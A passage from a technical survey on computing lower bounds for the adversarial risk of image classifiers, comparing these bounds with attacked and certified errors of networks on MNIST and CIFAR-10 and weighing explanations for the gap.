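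For the third step, Bhagoji and colleagues use a general assignment routine from SciPy, a Python library. The worst-case time of such routines grows as n³, so twice as many images can take eight times as long. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which ignores weights, takes time of order at most n^2.5. The distances don't depend on ε, so they need to be computed only once. The pairing for one budget is also a valid starting point for the next larger one.

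### Many classes, too many groups

With more than two classes, R* is 1 minus the smallest total weight of groups needed to cover the data, which is hard to compute because there are so many groups. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, counts more than 10^20 conceivable groups for ten classes of 100 points each.

One remedy is truncation, which allows only groups of at most L points but keeps every class and every point in the problem (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024, *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*). With fewer groups to choose from, the attacker can't do better than before, so the result is still a lower bound on R*. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that this also holds for cross-entropy and other convex losses.

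Truncation also caps the bound at 1 − 1/L, because each group covers at most L points and so the total weight is at least 1/L. For ten equally likely classes of 100 points, the numbers are as follows.

| Largest group allowed | Conceivable groups | Ceiling on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 451,000 | 0.50 |
| 3 | about 120 million | 0.67 |
| 4 | about 21 billion | 0.75 |
| 10 (no truncation) | about 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.90 |

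To estimate how far the truncated bound falls short of R*, we can take an optimal plan and replace each group of k > L points with all its subgroups of size L, in equal shares. The subgroups need k/L times as much weight to cover the same points. The shortfall is therefore at most (k/L − 1) times the weight of the groups of size k, summed over all k above L. In the triangle example at ε = 0.6, the group of three corners has weight 1/3, so with L = 2 the shortfall is at most 1/6. The actual shortfall is also 1/6, since pairs alone give 1/2 and R* is 2/3.

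This estimate requires the optimal plan, which is usually unavailable. A simpler check is to look for groups of L + 1 points that can meet. If there are none, there are no larger groups either, so truncation changes nothing.

García Trillos and colleagues build the list of groups step by step, joining groups that differ in one point and testing whether all the points in the union can be moved to a common point within the adversary's budget. The test is quick under ℓ∞, because checking pairwise distances is enough, and slower under ℓ2. Few groups pass at small budgets, so the method is practical even though multimarginal transport is NP-hard in general. On 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds for L = 2 and L = 3 were nearly identical wherever they were below 0.3.

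### The entropic method

The linear program has a row for each point and a column for each group, so with L = 3 it could have 120 million columns. As an alternative to solving it directly, García Trillos and colleagues subtract η times the entropy of the plan from the attacker's objective, where η is a small positive number. The best weight for a group e then has an explicit form,

z_e = exp( (Σ_{v in e} g_v − 1) / η ),

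with one potential g_v for each point. A group whose potentials add up to much less than 1 gets almost no weight.

A version of Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the potentials. It starts with all of them at 0 and selects the class whose points are furthest from having the right total weight. For each point v in that class, it adds η ln(p_v / w_v) to v's potential, where p_v is the point's weight in the data and w_v is the total weight of the groups that contain it. This multiplies the weights of those groups by p_v / w_v. Since no group contains two points of the same class, every point in the class then has the right weight. The update also changes the weights in other classes, so the algorithm repeats these steps until the remaining error is small.

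A final rounding step scales down groups that use too much of a point's weight and puts any unused weight in a group containing only that point. The rounded plan covers the data exactly, so it gives a valid lower bound even if the algorithm stopped early. Without rounding, the plan may have too little total weight, which would overstate the risk. However, García Trillos and colleagues report that skipping the step makes almost no difference.

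For a hard budget, the number of operations needed to come within δ of the truncated optimum is at most of order

L² K² G ln(Kn) / δ²,

where K is the number of classes, n the number of points per class and G the number of groups on the list. Ten times the accuracy may therefore cost a hundred times the work. For δ = 0.01, L = 3 and ten classes of 100 points, the theory calls for η of about 0.0001. García Trillos and colleagues find that larger values work well in practice, and give 0.05 as the customary choice.

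### Growing the list of groups

Truncation can be very inaccurate when many classes overlap, so Penka's method keeps large groups but generates only some of them. It relies on a standard fact about linear programs, that some optimal solution uses no more groups than there are points. With ten classes of 100 points each, at most 1,000 of the 10^20 groups are needed, though the method still has to find them.

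The search starts with a list of groups that each contain one point, which corresponds to no attack and a bound of 0. The algorithm solves the linear program for the current list and selects groups that the solution uses. It makes a new group from each of these by adding a point from another class, exchanging a point or removing one. If the points in the new group can meet, it adds the group to the list, and then it solves the program again. The bound is valid at every stage, and it never falls because the list only grows.

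For the triangle at ε = 0.6, the bound starts at 0, rises to 1/3 with the first pair and 1/2 with all three pairs, and reaches 2/3 when the full triangle is added. The last increase can be predicted from the potentials. With only the pairs available, each corner has a potential of 1/2, so the triangle's potentials add up to 3/2, above the limit of 1 for any group. For a hard budget, Penka adds every new group that can meet. When the attack is instead penalized by squared distance, he uses the potentials to discard new groups that can't raise the bound.

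The search may stall before it reaches the optimum. Penka expects fast progress at first, when almost any new group helps, and slower progress later. He tests the method on ten heavily overlapping synthetic classes and on 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. He chose both because truncation would seriously underestimate their risk.

### Why the sample bound tends to be too low

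Let h be an optimal classifier for the population, and let R*, the population value, be its error rate under the worst attack. Its expected error rate on a random sample, under the worst attack, is also R*. The sample bound is the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier can reach on that sample, so it can't be higher than the error rate of h there. On average, then, the sample bound is at most R*. It can be lower because the best classifier is chosen afresh for each sample and can exploit accidental gaps between the points.

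The same reasoning applies to subsets of a dataset. The best classifier for the full dataset has, on average, the same error rate on a subset as on the whole, but each subset may allow a better classifier. So the bound from 100 images per class is, on average, no higher than the bound from all available images.

An unlucky sample can still give a bound above R*, but rarely by much. The error rate of h on N independent inputs is an average of N results that are each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds R* by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). The same limit holds for the sample bound, in any number of dimensions. For 10,000 inputs and a probability of 5%, t is about 0.012, so a sample bound of 0.10 gives 95% confidence that R* is at least 0.088. A sample bound of 0 puts no useful lower limit on R*.

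### Identical classes that look separate

Suppose both classes follow the same standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier can tell them apart, so R* is 1/2 at every budget, including 0.

The squared distance between two independent draws is a sum of 3,072 squared differences, each averaging 2. The distance is therefore close to √6144, or about 78.4, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 5,000 draws from each class there are 25 million pairs, and the closest pair is likely to be about 73 apart. The sample bound therefore stays at 0 until ε reaches about 36.5, half that distance. It then climbs steeply, and by ε = 39 nearly every point can be matched with one from the other class.

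Below 36.5, a classifier can label the whole ball around each sampled point correctly. It then makes no errors on the sample under any attack, but does no better than guessing on new draws.

More data would hardly help, because the first conflict would appear at half the distance, around ε = 19.6, only with more than 10^212 draws from each class. Real images are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the data vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. But the example shows that a sample bound of 0 is compatible with any population value, including the largest possible.

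### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Pydi and Jog recognise that the sample bound stays at 0 for budgets where a perfectly robust classifier seems implausible. To fix this, they replace each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so that the two classes overlap. They also do this because people often add Gaussian noise to training images to make networks more robust.

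The lower bound on R* for the smoothed data comes from a two-stage coupling. The first stage pairs images from the two classes, as in the matching algorithm. The second applies the known coupling for Gaussians of equal width σ to the Gaussians centred on each pair of images. A pair a distance Δ apart contributes Q((Δ/2 − ε)/σ), where Q is the standard normal tail probability, or 1/2 once ε reaches Δ/2. The bound is the average of these contributions over all pairs.

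The largest noise level used, σ*, is half the mean distance between images of different classes. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it gives a bound of 0.25, compared with 0 for the sample without noise.

Roughly two thirds of this 0.25 is present even without an attack. For a pair at the mean distance, Δ/2 equals σ*, so the contribution at ε = 0 is Q(1), or 0.159. Variation in the distances around the same mean can only raise the average, because Q is convex for positive arguments.

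The figure of 0.159 follows from the definition of σ*, and readers can learn almost nothing about the data from it. Two single-point classes give 0.159 at ε = 0, even though a classifier can separate the original points perfectly. Two identical Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions also give about 0.159, but their true value is 1/2.

The noise is also far larger than the images. If every pair were at the mean distance, a bound of 0.25 at ε = 3 would imply a σ* of about 9.2, while pixel values range from 0 to 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical noise vector would then have a length of about 510, compared with a mean distance of about 18 between images. The bound vanishes with less noise. Even at σ = 1, which equals the full pixel range, a pair at the mean distance contributes less than one in a billion to the bound at ε = 3.

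Pydi and Jog conclude that no algorithm, even one trained with this noise, can have an adversarial error below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. That holds if the test images also contain the noise, but it doesn't follow for ordinary images, since training on noisy images doesn't force a classifier to make errors on clean ones. A bound for smoothed data at budget ε does apply to the original data at ε + r if no noise vector is longer than r, because the attacker can add the noise as part of the attack. With r around 510 this is useless, because a budget of 28 is enough to turn every possible image uniform grey.

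### Limit theorems

Kim and Kwon study how the sample value varies and how fast it approaches the population value when the attacker's penalty depends on the distance moved. Like their uniqueness theorem, these results require a strictly convex penalty, such as (distance/ε)², so they don't cover a hard limit on distance.

With a hard budget, the sample bound may not converge to the population value. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly over a vertical segment in the plane, and class 1 over an identical segment exactly 2ε to its right. The attacker can merge each point with the one at the same height, so R* = 1/2. But two randomly sampled points, one from each class, almost never have the same height, and at different heights they are more than 2ε apart. The sample bound is therefore 0 for every sample size. At any slightly larger budget, the sample bound converges to 1/2. Kim and Kwon note that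 the limit of the sample values can be too low but never too high.

Their first central limit theorem describes the scatter of the sample value. Let R_n be the value on n independent labelled inputs and E[R_n] its mean. Then

√n (R_n − E[R_n])

approaches a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance is that of g(X, Y), the optimal potential of a random labelled input. Since one can choose potentials between 0 and 1, the standard error of R_n is at most about 0.5/√n, or 0.005 for 10,000 inputs.

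The theorem requires the optimal potentials to be unique. With two classes, they are unique under the same conditions as the optimal soft classifier, which rule out a plan that pairs all the mass. If the plan pairs everything, one can add a constant to all the potentials of one class and subtract it from those of the other without losing optimality. The number of inputs from each class varies between samples, so the variance would depend on the constant chosen. For three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

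The theorem compares R_n with its mean, which may be far from the population value, so little variation in R_n across samples is not evidence of accuracy. In the example of identical Gaussians with a hard budget of 20, practically every sample of ordinary size gives R_n = 0, which is off by 1/2.

A second theorem compares sample and population directly, after adding the same random noise to both. The difference between the two smoothed values is then of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. The theorem requires unique potentials for the smoothed classes, noise with a sufficiently smooth density, such as Gaussian noise, and data without heavy tails, such as images or other bounded data. But the amount of noise stays fixed as n grows, so the sample value converges to the risk for noisy data, a limitation shared by Pydi and Jog's method. The theorem also doesn't specify how large n must be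 before the normal approximation is good.

Without smoothing, the guarantees depend heavily on the dimension d. Kim and Kwon take the classifier that is optimal for the sample and bound its expected excess risk on the population, assuming that the data have a finite third moment. Apart from constants, the bound is

- n^(−1/2) for d = 1;
- n^(−1/2) √ln(1 + n) for d = 2;
- n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

The proof bounds the excess risk by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the sample and the population. The same argument bounds the gap between the sample and population values.

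For d = 3,072 and n = 10,000, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.997. Halving it would take about 10^925 times as many inputs, and the constant in front of it also grows with d. For bounded data concentrated near a set of lower dimension, the rate improves to n^(−1/k) for any k that is greater than 2 and exceeds a suitable measure of that dimension. With k = 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as many inputs.

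Convergence is slow for identical Gaussians, although these rates are only upper bounds and don't rule out faster convergence. If each move carries a penalty of (distance/ε)², the attacker gains from merging two points only when they are less than about 1.41ε apart. With 5,000 draws from each class in 3,072 dimensions, the sample value therefore stays at 0 until ε is about 52, while the population value is 1/2 for every ε.

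Pydi and Jog ask for tighter bounds on how fast the conflict cost D_ε between samples approaches its value between the distributions under the hard budget. Kim and Kwon's rates don't apply here because their assumptions exclude the hard budget.

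## How do the bounds compare with the errors that attacks produce?

On colour photographs, networks under attack have much higher error rates than the sample bound. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the bound is 0, while strong published networks misclassify about a quarter of the test images. Interpreting this gap requires knowing which of these numbers must be larger.

### The order of bound, risk and attacked error

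When measured on the same data with the same budget, every model's adversarial risk is at least R*, the minimum adversarial risk over all classifiers. It is also at least the model's attacked error, because every harmful point an attack finds counts towards the risk, and the attack may miss others. These two lower bounds don't determine whether R* or the attacked error is larger.

The error an attack produces can be below, equal to or above R*, even for the same classifier. In the six-point example at ε = 1.75, R* is 1/3. For the classifier with its threshold at 9.5, an attack that leaves every point in place produces an error of 1/6, because only the point at 1.5 is on the wrong side. The coupling attack produces 1/3, and an attacker who knows the threshold reaches 1/2.

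An attacked error below R* shows that the attack was too weak. An experimenter who measures 1/6 in this example knows, without finding any of the missed inputs, that the attack missed at least 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of all inputs (it actually missed 1/3). This check could expose a defence that only hides useful gradients from the attacker. It works only where the bound is positive, since no attacked error can be below 0.

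If a model's error under attack is above R*, the difference between them is the least the model can be from the optimum, and a better attack can only widen that gap. This holds only if the gap is measured from R* itself, because truncation and similar shortcuts may give a number below R* and so may make the gap too large.

Some methods prove, for a given network and input, that no point within the budget receives a wrong label. The certified error is the share of inputs for which the network is wrong or the proof fails. Since a proof can fail on an input that is in fact safe,

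attacked error ≤ adversarial risk ≤ certified error.

A gap between the certified error and R* may therefore come partly from the method of proof.

A bound computed on the training images applies to every classifier's adversarial risk on those images. It also applies on average to new images, because the sample bound is on average no higher than the population value, and no network's expected adversarial risk on new images is below that value. However, the population value does not bound a network's adversarial risk on its own training images, which can be far lower, as the example of two identical Gaussian classes showed.

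### Two classes

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bounds with the errors that attacks produced in adversarially trained networks, using classes 3 and 7 from each of three datasets. They computed the bounds from 2,000 training images per class and attacked the networks on the same images with an ℓ2 version of PGD, so all the figures are for training data.

| Dataset and classes | Network | Accuracy without attack | ℓ2 budget beyond which training failed to converge |
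|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sneakers | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Up to these budgets, the networks learned something useful, but their errors under attack stayed above the bound. The gap grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues note that stronger attacks might exist, so the true gaps could be larger.

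The budgets in the last column are easier to interpret next to the smallest budget at which any images come into conflict. That budget is about 3 for the digits 3 and 7, and about 4 for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. These figures come from the 2021 cross-entropy bounds, which rise above 0 at the same budget as the bound for 0-1 loss.

On MNIST, training still converged at some budgets where errors were already unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, it failed at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, less than half the budget at which conflicts begin. A budget of 1.5 is enough to change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by about 7/255. Between 1.5 and roughly 4, some classifier could label nearly all the training images correctly under any attack, but this training method did no better than a constant label, which has a risk of 1/2.

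These breakdowns depend on the network and the training recipe. In the 2021 experiments, the ResNet-18 trained on two classes of Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, beyond the limit in the table. It achieved about 83% of the possible improvement over guessing, measured by cross-entropy under AutoAttack, and about 94% when trained on soft labels. So a network can come close to the bound, at least on simple images of two classes and at a budget where the bound is well above 0.

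For ℓ∞ attackers, Bhagoji and colleagues found the bounds much less informative. On MNIST the bound is 0 at almost every budget and then reaches 1/2 at ε = 0.5. At that budget, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so all pairs conflict. Below it, most pairs of digits remain distinguishable because they differ by almost the full range at some pixel. Adversarial training was effective up to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, so here too the networks stayed close to the optimum over much of the range of budgets. On CIFAR-10 the bound becomes positive only beyond 0.2, or 51/255, whereas the defences of the time had shown robust classification only up to 0.1.

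Pydi and Jog instead used classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They also added SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For cats and dogs, the sample bound stays at 0 up to an ℓ∞ budget of at least 40/255, so in each of the 25 million cat-dog pairs, at least one colour value differs by more than 80 of the 255 steps. This is a little lower than the 51/255 for cats and horses, perhaps partly because Pydi and Jog used 5,000 images per class instead of 2,000, which gives more chances of finding a close pair. They report very similar results for other pairs of classes.

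They attacked no networks, so their paper has no attack errors to compare with its bounds. Their bound of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 applies only to images with heavy Gaussian noise. The right comparison for a network's error on ordinary images is the sample bound of 0.

### Three classes

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with more classes and a stronger attack. They took 1,000 training images from each of three classes in MNIST (the digits 1, 4 and 7) and in CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships). With only three classes, they could solve the full linear program and compute R* exactly on the sample.

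They trained the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change within the ball. TRADES did better than PGD training in their tests. The MNIST network was a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 network was a much larger wide residual network with 28 layers. The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is one of the components of AutoAttack.

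The gap was large on both datasets, even at small budgets. On CIFAR-10, the attacked loss was not much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimum is close to 0. Always predicting the same label gives a risk of 2/3 with three equally frequent classes, so under attack the network was only slightly better than a rule that ignores the image. A second choice of three classes gave the same main findings.

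Dai and colleagues observe that this gap is much larger than those in the two-class studies and suggest that robust training fits data less well when there are more classes. Some of the difference arises because a classifier that has learned nothing is further from a bound of 0 when there are more classes: 1/2 with two, 2/3 with three and 0.9 with ten. The two-class training on CIFAR-10 had also failed completely beyond a budget of 1.5, so the gap there was already as large as it can be with two classes. The three-class result shows that networks fit the training data badly under attack, but it is weaker evidence that the number of classes is the cause.

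### Ten classes, with limits on both sides

For all ten classes and the full training sets, the exact program is too large to solve, so Dai and colleagues bound R* from below and above. Their lower bounds come from truncation to groups of two, three or four images. Their upper bound extends the Caro–Wei theorem, a graph theory result about sets of nodes with no lines between them.

The theorem rests on a random selection. Give every point v a weight w_v of at least 0, and draw points repeatedly with probabilities in proportion to the weights. Keep a point if it comes up before all the points with which it conflicts. No two of the kept points conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect all of them. The chance of keeping v is its own weight divided by the combined weight of v and the points in conflict with it. Some selection is at least as good as the average, and so

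R* ≤ 1 − Σ p_v w_v / (w_v + Σ_{u in conflict with v} w_u),

where p_v is the share of the data at v, and the outer sum includes only points with positive weight.

In the six-point example at ε = 1.75, equal weights give an upper limit of 4/9, above the true value of 1/3. The limit falls to exactly 1/3 if the point at 1.5 has a weight of 0, the points at 8 and 11 have a weight of 1/2 each, and the other three have a weight of 1. These weights are the probabilities of a correct label in one of the optimal solutions. Dai and colleagues likewise take their weights from the solution of the program truncated to pairs.

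At the smaller budgets, the lower and upper limits are almost equal. The upper limit starts to rise sharply at a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where the random selection becomes inefficient because each image conflicts with so many others. The trained networks' losses under attack exceed even the upper limit. Truncation therefore cannot explain the gap, and neither can the advantage of soft classifiers over deterministic ones, because a deterministic classifier attains the upper limit.

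Larger groups made surprisingly little difference. In the CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the search found 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four that the attacker could perturb to the same point, but including them did not change the bound. In the three-class problems, groups of three affected the bound only when the loss was above 0.4.

Dai and colleagues also tried a faster lower bound that needs only the two-class values. It assumes the attacker must name two classes, one of which is the true class. This information can only help the classifier, so the resulting error is still a lower bound for the original problem. With four equally likely classes, for example, the attacker might pair the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If the two-class values of R* are 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is their average, 0.15. The method works at larger budgets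 than the others, but its bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much looser.

For a comparison with certified models, Dai and colleagues looked up the best entries on a leaderboard.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Bound on the training set | Best certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

These gaps are harder to interpret than those for attacked networks because certified errors can exceed the true adversarial risk, and leaderboards normally measure them on test images. At a budget of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the best certified model was only slightly better than a classifier that always predicts the same label, which has an error of 0.9. An attack on the same model might have produced a considerably lower error, and the true risk would then lie between the two errors.

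García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) and García Trillos and García Trillos computed multiclass bounds, but neither group attacked a network for comparison. In the latter pair's MNIST experiment, the ℓ∞ curves rise in steps because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. The pair recommends such bounds as benchmarks for any family of models, but 50 images per digit are too few to give a demanding benchmark.

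### Recent errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The networks in these studies date from 2019 to 2023, and most were trained on a few thousand images. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a longer and more consistent record of testing. Researchers usually test at this budget with the full AutoAttack suite, which combines three attacks that use gradients with one that only queries the model. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the suite to the 10,000 test images.

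Frank cites a robust accuracy of 71%, which means an error of 0.29 under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74%. That is still an error of 0.26, or about 2,600 of the 10,000 test images.

The ten-class bound at this budget follows from the ℓ2 results of Dai and colleagues. Every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can make has an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.74, so an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2.0 can make it too. The bound on the full training set is 0 even for this stronger attacker, so it must also be 0 for the ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255.

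The two-class results agree and suggest a wide margin. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make two images identical only if none of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than 16 steps. Every cat image in the training set differs from every dog image by more than 80 steps in at least one value, so the budget would have to be at least five times as large before an attacker could make any such pair identical.

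The errors under attack are for test images, however, while the bound is for training images. The CIFAR-10 test set comes from the same source as the training set and is a fifth of its size. On average, the bound for a smaller sample is no higher, so the bound for the test images should also be 0 or very close to it. Some classifier could therefore label almost all of the 10,000 test images correctly under every attack at 8/255, although constructing it might require seeing those images.

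Overlap between the sampled classes, meaning that the attacker can make images of different classes coincide, therefore does not explain the 26% error at 8/255 or the training-set errors at the smaller ℓ2 budgets, where the bound is also 0 or close to 0. A better network would narrow the gap, but any error above 0 would still exceed what the sampled images make unavoidable.

The conclusion does not extend to the population value, which can be well above the sample bound. A trained network's certified error on a large test set is an upper limit for the population value, apart from sampling error, because no network's adversarial risk on new images can be lower than that value. If the leaderboard figures are test errors, the population value is at most about 0.6 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, and at most about 0.27 for MNIST at a budget of 1.52.

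At 8/255, the attacked error of 0.26 suggests a tighter upper bound on the population value but does not prove one, because AutoAttack may have missed some harmful points. If it missed very few, the population value lies between 0 and about 0.26, and the sample bound is compatible with both ends of that range. If the value is near 0, nearly all of the network's errors are avoidable in principle, and if it is near 0.26, almost none are.

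## Why do trained classifiers stay far from the bounds?

An explanation has to account for errors on both the training images and new images. Other classifiers would avoid the errors on the training images, but it is unknown what share of the errors on new images is avoidable.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper describes these as mutually exclusive, which is true if "robust" means an error below some fixed level. But an error of 0.26 can have several causes, each responsible for part of it.

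### A smooth classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in image datasets lie far enough apart for a smooth classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two sampled points of different classes are at least 2r apart, and give each input x the score

s(x) = [ d(x, class 0) − d(x, class 1) ] / (2r),

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest sampled point. At a class-1 point the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. At a class-0 point it is at most −1. Moving an input by δ changes each distance by at most δ, and so changes the score by at most δ/r. The sign of the score is therefore right at every sampled point for any budget below r.

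For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, r is at least 40/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack of size 8/255 can then lower a score of 1 to 0.8 at worst. The networks' errors on these training images are therefore not explained by a need for abrupt changes of label.

However, this classifier picks the class of the nearest training point, so it would do no better than guessing on new draws from the two identical Gaussian classes. The argument shows that errors on the training images come from the network or its training, but it doesn't establish what causes errors on new images.

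### Features that merge inputs

A network may be unable to represent the smooth rule. If its early layers map two inputs to the same features, no later layer can tell them apart. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) adapts the conflict test to this situation by holding the early layers fixed and treating them as a function F. Two inputs u and v of different classes are in conflict if the attacker can move u to u′ and v to v′, each within the budget, so that F(u′) = F(v′), even if u′ and v′ differ.

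Every conflict between the original inputs remains and new ones may appear, so the bound can rise but cannot fall. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

A layer of two ReLU units replaces negative coordinates with 0. An ℓ2 attacker needs a budget of about 6.02 to make the inputs u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5) identical, which is half the distance between them. A budget of 5 is enough to make their features identical, because the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and the layer maps both to (4, 0).

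When the network has several layers, finding the collision that needs the smallest perturbation is a non-convex problem. The search algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two inputs and moves between regions where the network is linear. It may miss collisions, but those it finds are real, so the resulting bound is valid.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed these bounds for pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under ℓ2 attacks. In a network with fully connected layers of 300 and 200 units, the first linear layer raised the lowest possible cross-entropy, and the first ReLU layer raised it considerably further. The second linear layer added little. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had higher bounds. Adversarial training produced better features than ordinary training, but each increase in the training budget helped less, and some layers trained at a larger budget were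 less robust than those trained at a smaller one.

A layer that never maps two different inputs to the same output gets the same bound as no layer, however badly it arranges the features for later layers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) points out that this makes the method uninformative for most convolutional networks, because their intermediate layers usually have far more values than the input. Wang and Cullina therefore use a random linear projection to reduce the dimension of the layer's output, then look for collisions there.

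Other studies differ on which layers matter. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* finds that earlier layers contribute most to the robustness of adversarially trained networks. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that when an attack fools a ResNet152 model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the intermediate features still largely match the original class. These findings can both be true because an attack aimed at the output doesn't need to disturb the layers before it.

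The ResNet-18 trained with soft labels on two classes of Fashion-MNIST came close to the bound for unrestricted classifiers, so architecture alone does not always force a large gap.

### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, and a learner that must estimate μ from examples. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse a version of this problem with d features, each with independent noise of variance 1. Each coordinate of μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, and the learner sees n labelled examples.

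If m grows in proportion to √d, a single example is enough to learn a useful ordinary classifier. But Schmidt and colleagues prove that learning a classifier that can resist an ℓ∞ attacker requires at least a constant times ε²d/ln d examples, and that a constant times ε²d is enough.

Bhagoji and colleagues remove the gap between these two limits by finding the lowest expected risk of any learning rule. The best estimate of μ is the sum of the examples, with the sign of class-0 inputs reversed, divided by m + n. The best learner then uses the classifier that would be optimal if this estimate were the true mean. Its expected adversarial risk is

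P( distance from V to the box [−ερ, ερ]^d ≤ ρT ), with ρ² = m(m + n)/n,

where V has d independent standard normal coordinates, T is another standard normal variable, and the distance is in ℓ2. (This formula treats a new example as having variance 1 around the estimate. Uncertainty about μ raises the variance to 1 + 1/(m + n), so ρT should be multiplied by the square root of that factor. The correction is below 0.5% in the example that follows, and the table includes it.)

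Let d = 10,000, m = 100 and ε = 0.05. A typical coordinate of μ is then about 0.1, twice the budget.

| Labelled examples | Lowest error without attack | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 50 | below 0.0001 | 0.005 |

A learner who knew μ would have an adversarial risk below one in a billion, so practically all of the 0.30 risk with ten examples comes from the lack of data. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues does not capture this risk, because it counts only samples for which the attacker can erase the entire estimate of μ, which almost never happens with ten examples.

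Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of image datasets, varying the subset size, and found that reaching a given test accuracy took significantly more images with an attack than without one. Not all of the extra data needs labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the adversarial risk into ordinary accuracy and the stability of predictions under small changes. A learner can improve stability with unlabelled images, which helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

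More training data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary classifiers' errors on unattacked inputs, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. This difference is a separate quantity from the distance to R*.

A shortage of data cannot explain errors on the training images, and it seems unlikely to fully explain errors on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million examples, most of them synthetic, and raised the best accuracy under attack only from 71% to 74%. But the synthetic images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10, so they may contain much less new information than the same number of photographs.

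### Hard computation

Bubeck and colleagues argue that there is often enough data, in principle, to learn a robust classifier. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers and knows that one of them has zero adversarial risk. If the learner chooses the candidate with the fewest errors under attack on the sample, on the order of (ln N)/δ examples are enough to bring its adversarial risk below δ. The Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues has about 2^d candidates in dimension d, so on the order of d examples suffice.

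The guarantee is less reassuring for images. If the candidates come from a family of image generators, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters in a generator. Generators can have millions of parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The procedure may also take exponential time, because it checks every candidate.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that some tasks allow no efficient shortcut for a large class of algorithms. These algorithms use statistical queries, which means that they learn only from approximate averages over the data and never from individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent and logistic regression fit this description. For any two ℓ2 budgets, one large and one small, there is a task in d dimensions with three properties:

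- An efficient algorithm learns an accurate ordinary classifier, and a linear one is enough.
- A number of examples polynomial in d is enough to learn a classifier that is robust at the large budget, if computing time is unlimited.
- Any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that is robust even at the small budget.

The construction starts with a standard Gaussian distribution and hides two well-separated distributions in a random subspace of it. A robust classifier has to find this subspace, but simple averages reveal almost nothing about where it is, because many of the two distributions' moments (averages of powers of the coordinates) match those of a Gaussian.

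The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but there is no evidence that the robust features of photographs are hidden in this way. The theorem also does not formally cover methods such as nearest neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues expect those methods to fail on their task too, because an input's distances to points in one class have almost the same distribution as its distances to points in the other. This kind of hardness also cannot explain why networks fail on their training images, where the smooth rule needs only distance calculations, although fitting a particular network to those images may still be hard.

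### Concentration of measure

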